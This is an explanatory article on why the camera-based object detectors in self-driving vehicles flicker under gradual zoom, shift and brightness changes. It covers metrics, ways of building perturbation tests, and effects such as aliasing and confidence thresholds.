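# How perception models in self-driving vehicles respond to gradual changes in video

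## What the perception stack does with video

The perception stack of a self-driving vehicle is the chain of software that turns sensor data, much of it video, into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Cameras deliver many frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. From one frame to the next, the car ahead may take up slightly more of the picture, the horizon may sit a pixel higher, or the light may dim a little. Even so, the list of objects sometimes changes a lot. A car may disappear from the list for one frame and then return, or the software may label it a truck for three frames. The usual tests can miss such errors because they score single images, but the software that steers the vehicle has to act on the sequence.

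### One car on its way through the stack

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their speed, and prediction forecasts their paths over several seconds. Planning then chooses a trajectory for the vehicle, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

Suppose a vehicle's camera delivers 20 frames a second and there is a car 50 m ahead. In each frame, the car fills a patch about 36 pixels wide and 30 high. A detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, processes the frame and outputs candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score resembles a probability, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that the detector is right eight times in ten. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*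 (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of weaknesses drawn up at Bosch, warns that neural networks' confidence scores are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data.

The stack then discards every detection that scores below the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also more real objects, and there is no agreed value. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the documentation of an open-source driving stack, gives 0.35 for the standard detector, which uses lidar (laser ranging) data, and 0.2 for the camera-only alternative. The designers had planned a high threshold for camera-only detection to reduce false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026),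 a simulation study at the US standards institute NIST, also uses 0.20 for each single detector.

Several of the surviving boxes may surround the same car. To find these duplicates, the software measures how much the boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If a box of 36 by 30 pixels slides sideways by 9 pixels, its old and new positions share 810 pixels out of 1,350, which makes an IoU of 0.6. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Some newer detectors, including the DETR models that Vassilev and colleagues tested, skip this step.

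In a simple stack, the stages before the tracker process each frame separately. The tracker compares new boxes with the objects it is already tracking and links matching ones into a track, a record of one object's detections over time and its estimated speed. The tracker in Autoware gives each object an identity number, estimates its velocity and publishes its tracks ten times a second, projected forward to the moment of publication. A single missed detection therefore does not necessarily affect the planner, though how long a track lasts without new detections depends on the tracker's rules. Prediction extends a detected car's track along the lanes of a stored map, and the planner chooses a path that keeps clear of it.

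Some vehicles do not run these stages as separate programs. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to actuation with a single neural network. Engineers call such systems end-to-end, though Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many of them keep structured intermediate steps. Waymo, for example, trains its model end to end, but the model still combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce explicit objects (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). When a system exposes its objects, testers can see them appear and disappear. A pure camera-to-control network has no such objects to inspect, so the same instability would have to show up in the steering or the planned path.

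### What the usual scores measure

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes people drew around the real objects. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object's box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it found. If an image set contains 100 cars and the detector reports 90 boxes, of which 81 are correct, precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.81.

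Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision removes this dependence on a single threshold. To compute it, testers sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes, and some benchmarks also average over several IoU limits.

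The large driving datasets score detections differently, as *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes. KITTI, an early benchmark, uses average precision. The Waymo Open Dataset adds a penalty for errors in an object's heading. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, because camera-only detectors often judge depth too poorly for IoU to be useful. None of these scores accounts for how the boxes in one frame relate to those in the next.

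The order of a video's frames does not affect its mAP. Suppose a car is in view for 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames a second. Detector A misses it in ten frames scattered over the clip, and detector B misses it in ten frames in a row. Both have a recall of 0.9 for this car, so a frame-level test, which scores each image separately and averages the scores, does not distinguish them by recall. But B leaves the vehicle without a detection of the car for half a second, in which the vehicle gets 10 m closer to the car at a closing speed of 20 m/s.

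Abrecht and colleagues raise two other objections to the average. It usually gives a distant object the same weight as a near one, although the near one generally matters more for safety, and it obscures results on hard cases when the test set is full of large, unobstructed objects, which are easier to detect. Higher detection scores also don't necessarily mean better driving, since a perception module can improve its scores in ways that, as Guan and colleagues put it, are "only weakly related to planning".

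Wang and colleagues compared 3D detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset and found no evident correlation between mAP and a stability score they had devised. Many of these detectors use lidar, so the result may not hold for camera-based ones, but it is still a good reason not to infer a detector's stability from its mAP.

### Gradual change and where it comes from

A gradual change is a change in scale, position or brightness that is small between neighbouring frames but adds up over many. Ordinary driving constantly produces all three kinds.

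Scale changes whenever the distance to an object changes. For an ideal camera without lens distortion, the pinhole formula gives the size of the image:

h = fH/Z

An object's height in the image, in pixels, is h = fH/Z, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and Z is its distance. With f = 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels high at 50 m. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and 20 frames a second, the car gets 1 m closer each frame. In the next frame it is 49 m away and 30.6 pixels high, an increase of about 2%, or 0.6 pixels.

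| Distance | Height in the image | Growth to the next frame | IoU of the two true boxes, if they share a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 2.0% | 0.96 |
| 25 m | 60 pixels | 4.2% | 0.92 |
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 11.1% | 0.81 |

The car's growth per frame roughly doubles each time the distance halves. Between 50 m and 25 m, its height in the image doubles over 25 frames, or 1.25 seconds, growing by at most about 4% per frame. Inside 10 m, the change is hardly gradual.

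When the formula is used to calculate distance from a box's height, a small wobble in the box can cause a large error in estimated speed. A box that is 29 pixels high when it should be 30 puts the car at 51.7 m instead of 50 m. If that 1.7 m error appears within a twentieth of a second, it produces a false speed of more than 30 m/s. Real trackers smooth their estimates for this reason, and vehicles with lidar or radar can measure the distance directly.

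Objects change position in the image when the camera turns or moves. Braking tips the vehicle's nose down, and with the same camera, half a degree of pitch shifts near and far objects alike by about 9 pixels, nearly a third of the height of the car at 50 m. Spread over ten frames, that is less than a pixel per frame. A slipped camera mount adds a constant offset, or one that grows over days if the mount keeps loosening. Vibration fits the definition less well because its shifts reverse and do not accumulate. But a car body that sways once or twice a second moves the picture in one direction for five to ten frames at a time, and over those frames the shift is gradual.

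Brightness changes on very different time scales. A tunnel entrance darkens the scene within a second or two, while the camera's automatic exposure brightens the image to compensate. Dusk takes tens of minutes, so consecutive frames differ by far less than the sensor noise. Low sun can cause lens glare that moves across the image as the road bends.

Vassilev and colleagues varied the weather and lighting in 972 simulated approaches to a stop sign and found that fog and the height of the sun affected the detectors most. Their lowest sun setting was 10 degrees below the horizon, which tests darkness more than glare. They held the weather and lighting constant within each approach, so their result doesn't show how a detector responds while the light is changing.

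### Robustness, stability and brittleness

Robustness and prediction stability are easy to confuse. Robustness is the extent to which predictions stay correct when something perturbs the input. Prediction stability is how little predictions change between neighbouring frames, beyond the changes the scene requires. For example, if an approaching car grows by 2% a frame in the video, the box around it should grow too, and that growth does not count as instability.

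Judging robustness requires ground truth, whereas stability can be measured by comparing predictions with each other, for instance by counting how often the label changes from one frame to the next. A detector that calls a van a truck in every frame is perfectly stable but wrong. Conversely, most people would call a detector robust if it found the car in 95% of frames at every level of brightness, yet at 20 frames a second it would miss the car once a second on average. If those misses are isolated, the result is flicker, in which a detection or class label disappears or changes for a few frames and then returns.

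*Albireo* (2026), a paper on efficient video detection, explains flicker as a drop in the detector's confidence below its threshold from one frame to the next. Partial occlusion, motion blur or a change in lighting or scale can cause this drop while the object remains visible. Wang and colleagues add causes unrelated to the road, such as sensor noise and computations that do not give exactly the same result twice. In one of their examples, flickering boxes lead the tracker to link the wrong detections and compute an abnormal speed. They argue from this that stability involves more than robustness.

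Abrecht and colleagues treat the same behaviour as one form of a wider weakness, brittleness. A network is brittle if a change to the input that does not alter the meaning of the scene can cause a large change in the prediction. In their example, a network detects a person in a picture of a monkey after someone pastes a guitar over it. Across consecutive video frames, a brittle network detects an object only sporadically, or its confidence varies widely, even though the input has barely changed. The components that receive the detections, such as the tracker, then have to handle these inconsistent detections.

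Brittleness does not always lead to dangerous driving. The paper takes its chain of cause and effect from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles whose systems work as built but may still fall short of the task. A weakness in the network has no effect until some condition triggers it and makes the output wrong, which may or may not lead to hazardous driving. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, the vehicle stops anyway. In these terms, a gradual change is a trigger that can lead to a faulty output, such as a failure to detect a car.

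The Bosch catalogue is based on expert judgement and has no measurements of its own, but others had seen the effect in recorded video. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often lost objects from one frame to the next even when there was little motion. Their detections also differed between the left and right images of a stereo camera, which show the same instant from slightly different positions, so the effect can occur without time passing. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) reports that the number of detected objects varied noticeably on a road clip whose true content hardly changed. The variation was much larger for the light YOLOv5 models than for the heavier EfficientDet.

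Confidence does not always rise as an object comes closer. Vassilev and colleagues simulated an approach to a stop sign on a rainy night, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign. The mean confidence of five detectors rose to 0.68 at about 17 m, fell to 0.55 three metres closer, and passed 0.75 only at around 12.5 m. The drop is hard to attribute to distance alone, because the visible part of the sign may also have changed during the approach.

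## How gradual changes are reproduced in test video

When a vehicle approaches an object like the half-hidden stop sign, several things change at once. Testers instead use a formula to alter existing pictures one property at a time. Since they know exactly what they changed, they can also calculate where each object should be in the altered picture.

### Formulas for zoom, shift and brightness

To zoom or shift a picture, the tester moves every point in it:

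x' = s(x − c) + c + d

Here x is the point's old horizontal position in pixels, x' is its new position, c is the centre of the picture, s is the zoom factor and d is the shift. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical position. With s = 1.1 and d = 0, a point 200 pixels to the right of the centre moves to 220 pixels to the right of it. The corners of the ground-truth boxes need the same transformation. Trackers use this kind of transformation to compensate for camera motion. *Beyond the Survey* (2026), a study of tracking methods, notes that scaling changes an object's size while translation changes only its position.

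For brightness, the tester changes the value I of each pixel:

I' = clip(aI + b)

The gain a multiplies the value, the offset b adds to it, and the clip function keeps the result within the permitted range, usually 0 to 255.

To make a gradual change, the tester makes s, d, a and b functions of the frame number t instead of keeping them constant throughout the clip. For example, a = 1 − 0.01t darkens the picture by one more percentage point in each frame, reaching 40% after 40 frames.

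For each pixel in the new picture, the software calculates which point of the old picture belongs there. That point usually lies between two pixels. With the centre at 500 and s = 1.1, new pixel 700 comes from position 681.8, so linear interpolation mixes 18% of pixel 681 with 82% of pixel 682. This mixing blurs the picture slightly, and the amount of blur depends on where the point falls. If d grows by a quarter of a pixel per frame, every fourth frame is a sharp copy of the original and the frames halfway between are the most blurred. A detector that flickers in the same rhythm may be reacting to the blur rather than the motion.

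*World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026), which studies how networks represent video, controls for the interpolation and border effects of transforming frames. It applies transformation A to one frame of a pair and an opposite transformation of equal size, B, to the other, then compares these mixed pairs with pairs in which both frames get A or both get B. The interpolation and border effects are closely matched, but only the mixed pairs contain extra motion. The transformations range from a quarter of a pixel with 0.05° of rotation to 4 pixels with 0.8°. The same control would work for a driving detector.

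Shifting a picture to the right leaves an empty strip on the left, and zooming out leaves an empty border on all sides. If the tester fills the gap with black, the picture gains a hard edge that moves during the ramp. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a paper on industrial inspection, fills the gap by repeating the outermost pixels. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) avoids the gap by cropping the test picture from a larger one and moving the crop, so that real content comes in at the side.

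A high-resolution recording lets a tester zoom in further without stretching any pixels. Aher (2026) recorded the footage for *DRIVE-C*, a set of altered driving videos, at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and released the clips at 1,280 by 720. With the original recordings, a tester could zoom in threefold at the released resolution before having to stretch any pixels.

Clipping destroys information. With a = 1.3, pixels of 200 and 230 both become 255, and darkening the altered frame afterwards does not restore the contrast between them. It is therefore safer to accumulate changes in the parameters and apply them to each frame's recorded original, which prevents clipping losses from building up across frames.

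### A zoom ramp, frame by frame

Suppose the tester raises the zoom from 1.0 to 1.2 over 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. The zoom factor in frame t is then s = 1 + 0.005t. A car that starts at 30 pixels high grows to 36 pixels, and its height increases by at most 0.5% per frame.

A point 450 pixels to the right of the centre reaches the edge, at 500 pixels, when s = 500/450, or about 1.11. In frame 22 it is at 499.5 pixels, and in frame 23 it is at 501.75, outside the picture. A small object there disappears after about 22 frames, and a detector is correct to stop reporting it. A test script that checks every frame for all the objects in the first frame would count this as an error.

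Larger objects leave the picture gradually. If a car 60 pixels wide is centred on the same point, its right edge leaves in frame 9 and its left edge in frame 39. For the 30 frames in between, only part of the car is visible, and the tester needs a rule for scoring it. One option is to score only objects that stay fully in the picture until the end, which here means those within 417 pixels of the centre. This rule is simple, but it excludes objects at the sides of the picture, which might include a pedestrian about to step into the road. Alternatively, the tester can trim the true boxes at the picture's edge and stop scoring an object once too little of it is visible.

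In a real approach at a constant closing speed, objects grow faster in the image as they get closer, whereas a linear ramp enlarges them at a constant rate. Closing from 60 m to 50 m at 5 m/s also enlarges a car by a factor of 1.2 over 40 frames, but the factor at frame t is 60/(60 − 0.25t), which is 1.09 at the halfway point instead of 1.10. That difference hardly matters, but over an approach from 50 m to 10 m, the halfway factor is 1.67, while a linear ramp would give 3.

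A shift ramp can follow measured camera motion. *Predicting Road Surface Anomalies by Visual Tracking of a Preceding Vehicle* (2025) plots a camera's pitch as its car crosses a speed bump, estimated both from the video and from a smartphone's motion sensor. The video estimate worked better because errors in the phone's angle built up over time. A pitch angle θ moves the picture by roughly f·tan θ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, so a tester could convert the pitch curve into values of d.

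Comparing a zoom with a shift or a rotation requires a common unit, because a rotation of a given number of degrees and a shift of the same number of pixels can differ in strength by more than a factor of ten. *SNF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated video from fixed cameras, uses the average distance that points in the picture move. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, zooming in by a factor of 1.2 moves points horizontally by 50 pixels on average. A horizontal shift of 50 pixels has the same average, but it also moves an object in the centre, which the zoom leaves in place.

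### Four test designs

| Design | Does the scene move? | Does the strength change between frames? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity sweep on separate images | No | No, each strength is a separate test | Short failures between two strengths |
| Fixed perturbation held over a clip | Yes | No | Failures that only a changing input causes |
| Ramp within a clip | Yes, unless the tester starts from a still image | Yes, by a known amount | Real effects that the formula leaves out |
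| Pairs of frames from natural video | Yes | Yes, by an unknown amount | The cause of a failure |

The best-known severity sweep is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) similarly applies snow, rain and fog to nuScenes driving data, at three strengths each. Sweeps are easy to run and show roughly how much perturbation a model can tolerate, but they can miss brief failures between levels. Five zoom levels from 1.0 to 1.2 are 0.05 apart, which is ten frames of the ramp above, so a detector could lose a car for three frames between two levels without affecting the results.

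DRIVE-C holds the perturbation fixed. Aher took ten driving clips of 128 frames, each a little over four seconds long, and applied 12 corruptions at five strengths, producing 600 altered clips. For overexposure and underexposure, he changed the gain of the whole image until highlights clipped or shadows turned black. Every altered clip matches its clean original pixel for pixel in alignment, so a tester can run a detector on both and compare the results frame by frame. The set has no ground-truth boxes, so a tester cannot use it to determine which detection is right when the two differ.

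For a detector that processes each frame separately, a ramp is no stricter a test than a sweep. The order of the frames doesn't affect its output, so a sweep of 41 closely spaced strengths on one still image gives the same detections as a 41-frame ramp on that image. The order matters when the system includes a tracker or a network that combines several frames. On a moving clip, the tester also needs to run the unaltered version, since detections may flicker there too.

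The industrial study varies the strength at random, giving each test image one of seven conditions. This is a sensible way to check whether a single threshold works for all seven, but in a driving video it would make the brightness jump from frame to frame instead of changing gradually.

### Sequences from photographs and from real video

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, an early dataset of gradual changes. They made sequences of more than 30 frames from each photograph, using ten kinds of perturbation. In the two noise sequences, every frame is the original photograph with fresh noise. In the other eight, which include brightness, scaling, translation, rotation and tilt, each frame slightly alters the previous one. In the translation sequence, for example, the photograph slides from right to left by one pixel per frame.

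In ImageNet-P, the scene in the photograph does not change, so any change in the predicted label comes from the perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored classifiers by flip probability, the share of pairs of neighbouring frames in which the predicted label differs. But ImageNet-P tests only one label for the whole photograph, and the score does not cover bounding boxes, object tracks or traffic.

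Gu and colleagues took their changes from real video instead. They picked 56,209 anchor frames, each from a separate shot, from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 short video segments. They then added the five frames before each anchor and the five after it, at 15 frames a second. They used the time between a frame and its anchor, at most a third of a second, as the strength of the perturbation. Quite a lot can happen in that time, and nobody checked whether the neighbouring frames still looked alike.

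*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) added a human check that nearby frames look similar. Shankar, Dave and colleagues took up to ten frames on either side of each anchor frame, and four trained annotators reviewed the resulting 71,660 pairs. The annotators saw one pair at a time because people easily overlook large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They rejected about 19% of the pairs, for example because the object had moved a lot, the picture had blurred, or a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. This left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

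The review changed the results less than one might expect from the number of rejected pairs. For one representative classifier, it reduced the measured loss of accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on one of the two sets and by 1.1 on the other. In driving tests, a filter strict enough to remove every pair with fast motion or blur, which are common on the road, would also remove some of the situations in which steady detection matters most.

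### PerturbationDrive and the missing ramps

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an open-source tool that alters recorded images or the live camera stream of a driving simulator. In a simulator, the tool intercepts each frame, changes it and passes it to the driving software, fast enough to handle 30 frames a second.

The tool has 38 static perturbations, including scaling, translation and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. Its "dynamic" perturbations vary over time. Some overlay a pre-recorded clip of rain, snow, smoke or glare on the picture. Others simulate individual drops or snowflakes that stick to the lens and drift across it. These effects move smoothly, but their strength setting stays fixed while they play. The tool's "greedy" mode raises the strength from one simulator run to the next until the vehicle fails, but not during a run.

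A tester could add a gradual perturbation to PerturbationDrive. Each perturbation is a function that receives an image and a strength, so the new one would have to count frames itself. Stepping through the five built-in strengths during a clip would not produce a gradual change, because the strength would jump four times and stay constant in between.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used an extended version of the tool on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They used 41 camera perturbations at five fixed strengths. The set includes higher and lower brightness, but no plain zoom or shift. Its "zoom blur" smears the picture as a rapid approach would, but does not enlarge it from frame to frame.

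A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no driving study that clearly changes zoom, shift or brightness steadily within a clip. Carmakers may run such tests without publishing them. *NCGR* (2026), a study of detectors that combine input from several cameras, distinguishes static from dynamic errors in the cameras' orientation and limits both to a maximum angle, but this limit alone does not make the error grow steadily from frame to frame.

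Outside driving, some tests do make a change gradually stronger during a video. *SNF-Bench* uses zooms, shifts and rotations that increase over time. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models that answer questions about video detect camera motion, using zooms of 1.2 to 3.0 that grow linearly or exponentially and sideways pans of 10 to 200 pixels a second. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of corruptions, including brightness, within short sequences of cropped objects from YouTube videos. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) applies lighting and camera-motion effects that stay coherent across frames, but it also tests question-answering models. The same technique could be used to test driving detectors and trackers, but this has not been done.

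### What a digital change leaves out

Digital zoom imitates a longer lens. In the pinhole formula, it increases the focal length, whereas a real approach reduces the distance. When a vehicle drives 10 m forward, a car that was 60 m away grows by 20%, a road sign that was 20 m away doubles in size, and a building that was 200 m away grows by only 5%. This difference is parallax, and a zoomed still picture lacks it because digital zoom enlarges everything equally. Digital zoom also cannot reveal detail that the camera did not record, or anything hidden behind a parked van. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) uses parallax as one of its tests of realism, checking whether near and far objects move relative to each other as they would in the real world.

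Zooming or shifting the picture also makes it inconsistent with the camera's stored calibration, the record of its focal length, position and orientation. After a 1.2× zoom, software that estimates distance from a car's height in the picture places a car 41.7 m away when it is actually 50 m away. A shift can cause similarly large errors when the software uses the point where the car touches the road. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that point is 30 pixels below the horizon for a car 50 m away. If the tester moves the picture down by 9 pixels, the calculated distance drops to 38.5 m, even if the detector has placed its box perfectly.

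Whether that counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. To test the detector's stability, the tester should update the calibration along with the picture. To test what happens when a camera mount slips, the tester should leave the calibration unchanged, as in *NCGR*, where the cameras' real orientation differs from the stored one. Its smallest reported limit is 3° per axis. A rotation of that size would move the picture by about 52 pixels in the camera above, far more than a gradual shift between neighbouring frames. On a vehicle with lidar, the altered picture also won't match the lidar data unless the tester changes both.

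Changes in brightness are hard to reproduce realistically because a real camera reacts to them. At a tunnel entrance, automatic exposure lengthens the exposure time or raises the sensor's amplification, which adds motion blur or noise. A brightness formula applied to finished video adds neither, and it alters footage that already contains any adjustments the camera made while recording. Aher set the camera by hand where possible and kept the white balance fixed in daytime recordings, so that the colours would not vary from frame to frame. This leaves fewer camera adjustments in the footage before the formula is applied, but makes it less like footage from a camera with automatic exposure.

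Some evidence suggests that simple formulas are still useful. Gu and colleagues compared 24 trained classifiers and found that their robustness to small shifts correlated at 0.97 with their robustness to natural changes between video frames. The correlation was 0.93 for brightness and slightly negative for pixelation. Shifts and brightness changes therefore seem to be good ways to rank classifiers by their robustness to natural changes. However, a detector may fail at a different rate on the road than in these tests, and the comparison did not include zoom.

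### How large a change the test may use

Any detector fails if the picture becomes dark enough, so a test needs a limit beyond which failure no longer counts. *DeepTest* (2017), an early method for testing self-driving software, tested whether the steering angle stayed nearly the same under geometric changes with "small parameter values", a phrase that doesn't specify how small the values must be.

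In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues propose that if a change does not affect what a person recognises, it should not affect the detector either. Their requirement specifies a precisely defined transformation, a permitted range for its parameters, and how each output should respond. For instance, when the picture shifts, each bounding box should move by the same amount and keep its size and class, and no detection should appear or disappear.

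To find the range of changes that people can't see, one study increases the strength of a change step by step and uses a formula that models human vision to assess the result. In a test with random noise on one street photograph, the formula rated noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 labelled an ordinary sign as a traffic light and found a car it had previously missed. The upper limit is hard to believe, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the figures suggest, a variance of 0.067 means a typical deviation of about a quarter of the full range, which most people would surely notice. The idea is sound, but the limits should be checked with real viewers.

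Leonhard and colleagues had three human assessors independently increase each static perturbation until they could no longer confidently choose a driving action from the picture. The developers set the maximum just below the point on which the assessors agreed and divided the range beneath it into five equal steps. This limit allows much larger changes than one that requires them to be invisible. It suits zoom and shift better, because people can see that a picture has grown by 20% and still recognise the car.

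Both methods evaluate still images, so they limit the total size of a ramp but not its speed. A tester could reach a permitted zoom of 1.2 in 40 frames or in one. The speed limit has to come from how quickly images change in real driving. A zoom ramp of 2% to 4% per frame demands no more than an ordinary approach, because the car in the earlier example grew at that rate between 50 m and 25 m.

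## Why a smooth change can produce a sudden error

A car that grows by only 2% per frame can disappear from the detector's output between one frame and the next. Usually, the confidence score first moves more than the change in the image would suggest, for reasons that depend on whether position, scale or brightness is changing. A fixed limit, such as the confidence threshold, then turns the score into a yes or a no.

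### Position and the sampling grid

Most camera detectors contain a convolutional network. Each of its layers slides a small filter across the picture, multiplies the values under it by the filter's weights and adds up the results. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, this operation on its own gives the same output moved one place to the right, except at the edges. Engineers call this equivariance, and a detector needs it because its boxes should move with the objects. A classifier, which gives the whole picture one label, needs invariance, which means that the label stays the same when the object moves.

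Some layers keep only every second value in each direction to save computation. Suppose a filter responds to a thin pole, and one row of its output is 0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0. The layer keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, which are 0, 3, 3, 0. If the pole moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, and the layer keeps 0, 0, 9, 0, so the strongest response triples. If the pole moves another pixel, the layer keeps 0, 0, 3, 3, which is the original pattern shifted one place to the right.

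This effect is called aliasing. The samples are too far apart to capture the detail, so the result depends on where they fall. Smoothing the row before sampling it weakens the effect, and one of the remedies relies on this. Some networks instead keep the larger value of each pair, which here gives 0, 9, 3, 0 before the move and 0, 3, 9, 0 after it. This keeps the peak value, but the values around it still change.

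Networks stack several of these layers. After five of them, neighbouring values are 32 pixels apart, and only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels reproduces the same values in every layer. A car 36 pixels wide covers little more than one cell of that grid. If it drifts sideways by half a pixel per frame, it takes 64 frames to move 32 pixels, and its score can rise and fall during that time even though the car looks the same.

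Azulay and Weiss (*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, 2018) found that classifiers were sensitive to small shifts and concluded that modern networks were less shift-invariant. Gu and colleagues dispute the conclusion about modern networks. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on full-size pictures but tested them on pictures embedded in a larger image, which looked quite different from the training data. When Gu and colleagues moved the crop instead, the more accurate classifiers were also more robust to shifts.

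The sampling grid may have affected their results. The classifiers withstood shifts of 4 and 8 pixels better than shifts of 1 or 16, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the convolutional design. This explanation fits the results for 1, 4 and 8 pixels. A 4-pixel shift stays aligned with the sampling grid through the first two halvings of resolution and an 8-pixel shift through the first three, while a 1-pixel shift is misaligned from the first. But a 16-pixel shift stays aligned through four halvings, so it should do the least harm, and it did about as much as a 1-pixel shift. A longer shift also brings more new content into the picture, which may explain the discrepancy.

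A one-pixel move can change individual pixel values a lot. If a dark tyre with a value of 40 meets a bright road with a value of 200, a one-pixel move changes the pixels along the edge by 160. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of video frames 66 milliseconds apart and recorded the largest change to any pixel value in each pair. The mean of these largest changes was 213, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255.

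Research on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network, typically limits the largest change to any pixel value to 16. Only 1.6% of the ordinary frame pairs stayed within that limit, as did fewer than 0.01% of the pairs in which a classifier went from right to wrong. The largest change doesn't show much about the rest of the picture, but a network that resists adversarial changes of this size could still give flickering output on video.

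### Scale and the choice of feature level

A coarse grid loses distant cars, and a fine one has difficulty taking in a whole lorry at close range. Many detectors therefore use several grids, called feature levels, and assign objects to them by size. Detectors that first propose boxes and then classify them often use this rule:

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋

Here w and h are the box's width and height in pixels, the brackets mean rounding down, and the values on level k are 2ᵏ pixels apart. Boxes with √(wh) below 112 pixels go to level 2, the finest, where the values are 4 pixels apart. Boxes with √(wh) of at least 112 but below 224 pixels go to level 3, where the values are 8 pixels apart.

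The car that measures 36 by 30 pixels at 50 m measures 120 by 100 at 15 m. Its √(wh) is 109.5, so it belongs to level 2. One frame later, at 14 m, its √(wh) is 117.4 and it belongs to level 3. The car has grown by only 7%, but the values that determine its class and score now come from a different grid with half the resolution, so the score can jump. If the vehicle follows the car at a steady 14.7 m, slight changes in the size of the proposed box are enough to switch the level back and forth.

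In other detectors, every level proposes boxes for every object, and size is used only in training, when each level learns from objects in its own size range. An object near a boundary then receives candidate boxes from two levels, and either may have the higher score. Overlapping the ranges makes the switch between levels more gradual. The size of the score change at a boundary depends on the network and its training, so the formula indicates where jumps may occur but not how large they will be. Zooming also moves the object's edges across the sampling grid, so the effects of scale and position are hard to separate.

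### Brightness, contrast and unfamiliar light

Multiplying pixel values by a gain below 1 darkens a picture and also reduces its contrast. If a car has a pixel value of 60 and the road behind it has a value of 80, a gain of 0.4 changes them to 24 and 32, which reduces the difference from 20 to 8. In a night scene, the same gain turns values of 5 and 6 both into 2 after rounding, so the edge between them disappears. At the bright end, clipping removes the edge between a white van and the bright sky behind it by setting both to the maximum value.

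Fading contrast can switch off a response inside the network completely. Many layers add a fixed number to each filter's output and set negative results to zero. Suppose an edge filter outputs 20 and the fixed number is −10, so the layer passes on 10. At half the contrast, the filter outputs 10, so the layer passes on 0 and later layers that use this edge no longer receive a signal for it.

Gaps in the training data make this worse. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks could outperform people on distortions included in their training but were much more brittle than people on other distortions. In their own tests, classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs lost 27% of their accuracy on average when labeling YouTube frames without further training. Dusk or low sun can gradually take a driving detector from familiar to unfamiliar conditions, and its scores may then drift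 down.

### How 0.52 becomes a missing car

Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5 and a car's score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 over eight frames, losing 0.005 per frame. This decline alone would make the car disappear once. But if the sampling grid also raises the score by 0.01 in one frame and lowers it by 0.01 in the next, the detection flickers. The car disappears in frame 3, returns in frame 4, disappears in frame 5, returns in frame 6 and is gone from frame 7 onwards.

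An object can disappear from a detector's list even when the network's output hardly changes. Many detectors convert a raw score z into a confidence with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and list only the objects whose confidence is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an object is dropped when its confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.48, which takes a fall of only 0.16 in z. The same fall in z lowers a confidence of 0.95 to about 0.94, and the object stays on the list. The objects that flicker on and off the list therefore tend to be ones the detector is already unsure about, such as distant or half-hidden ones. Lowering the threshold does not remove the problem, because other objects will then have confidences close to it.

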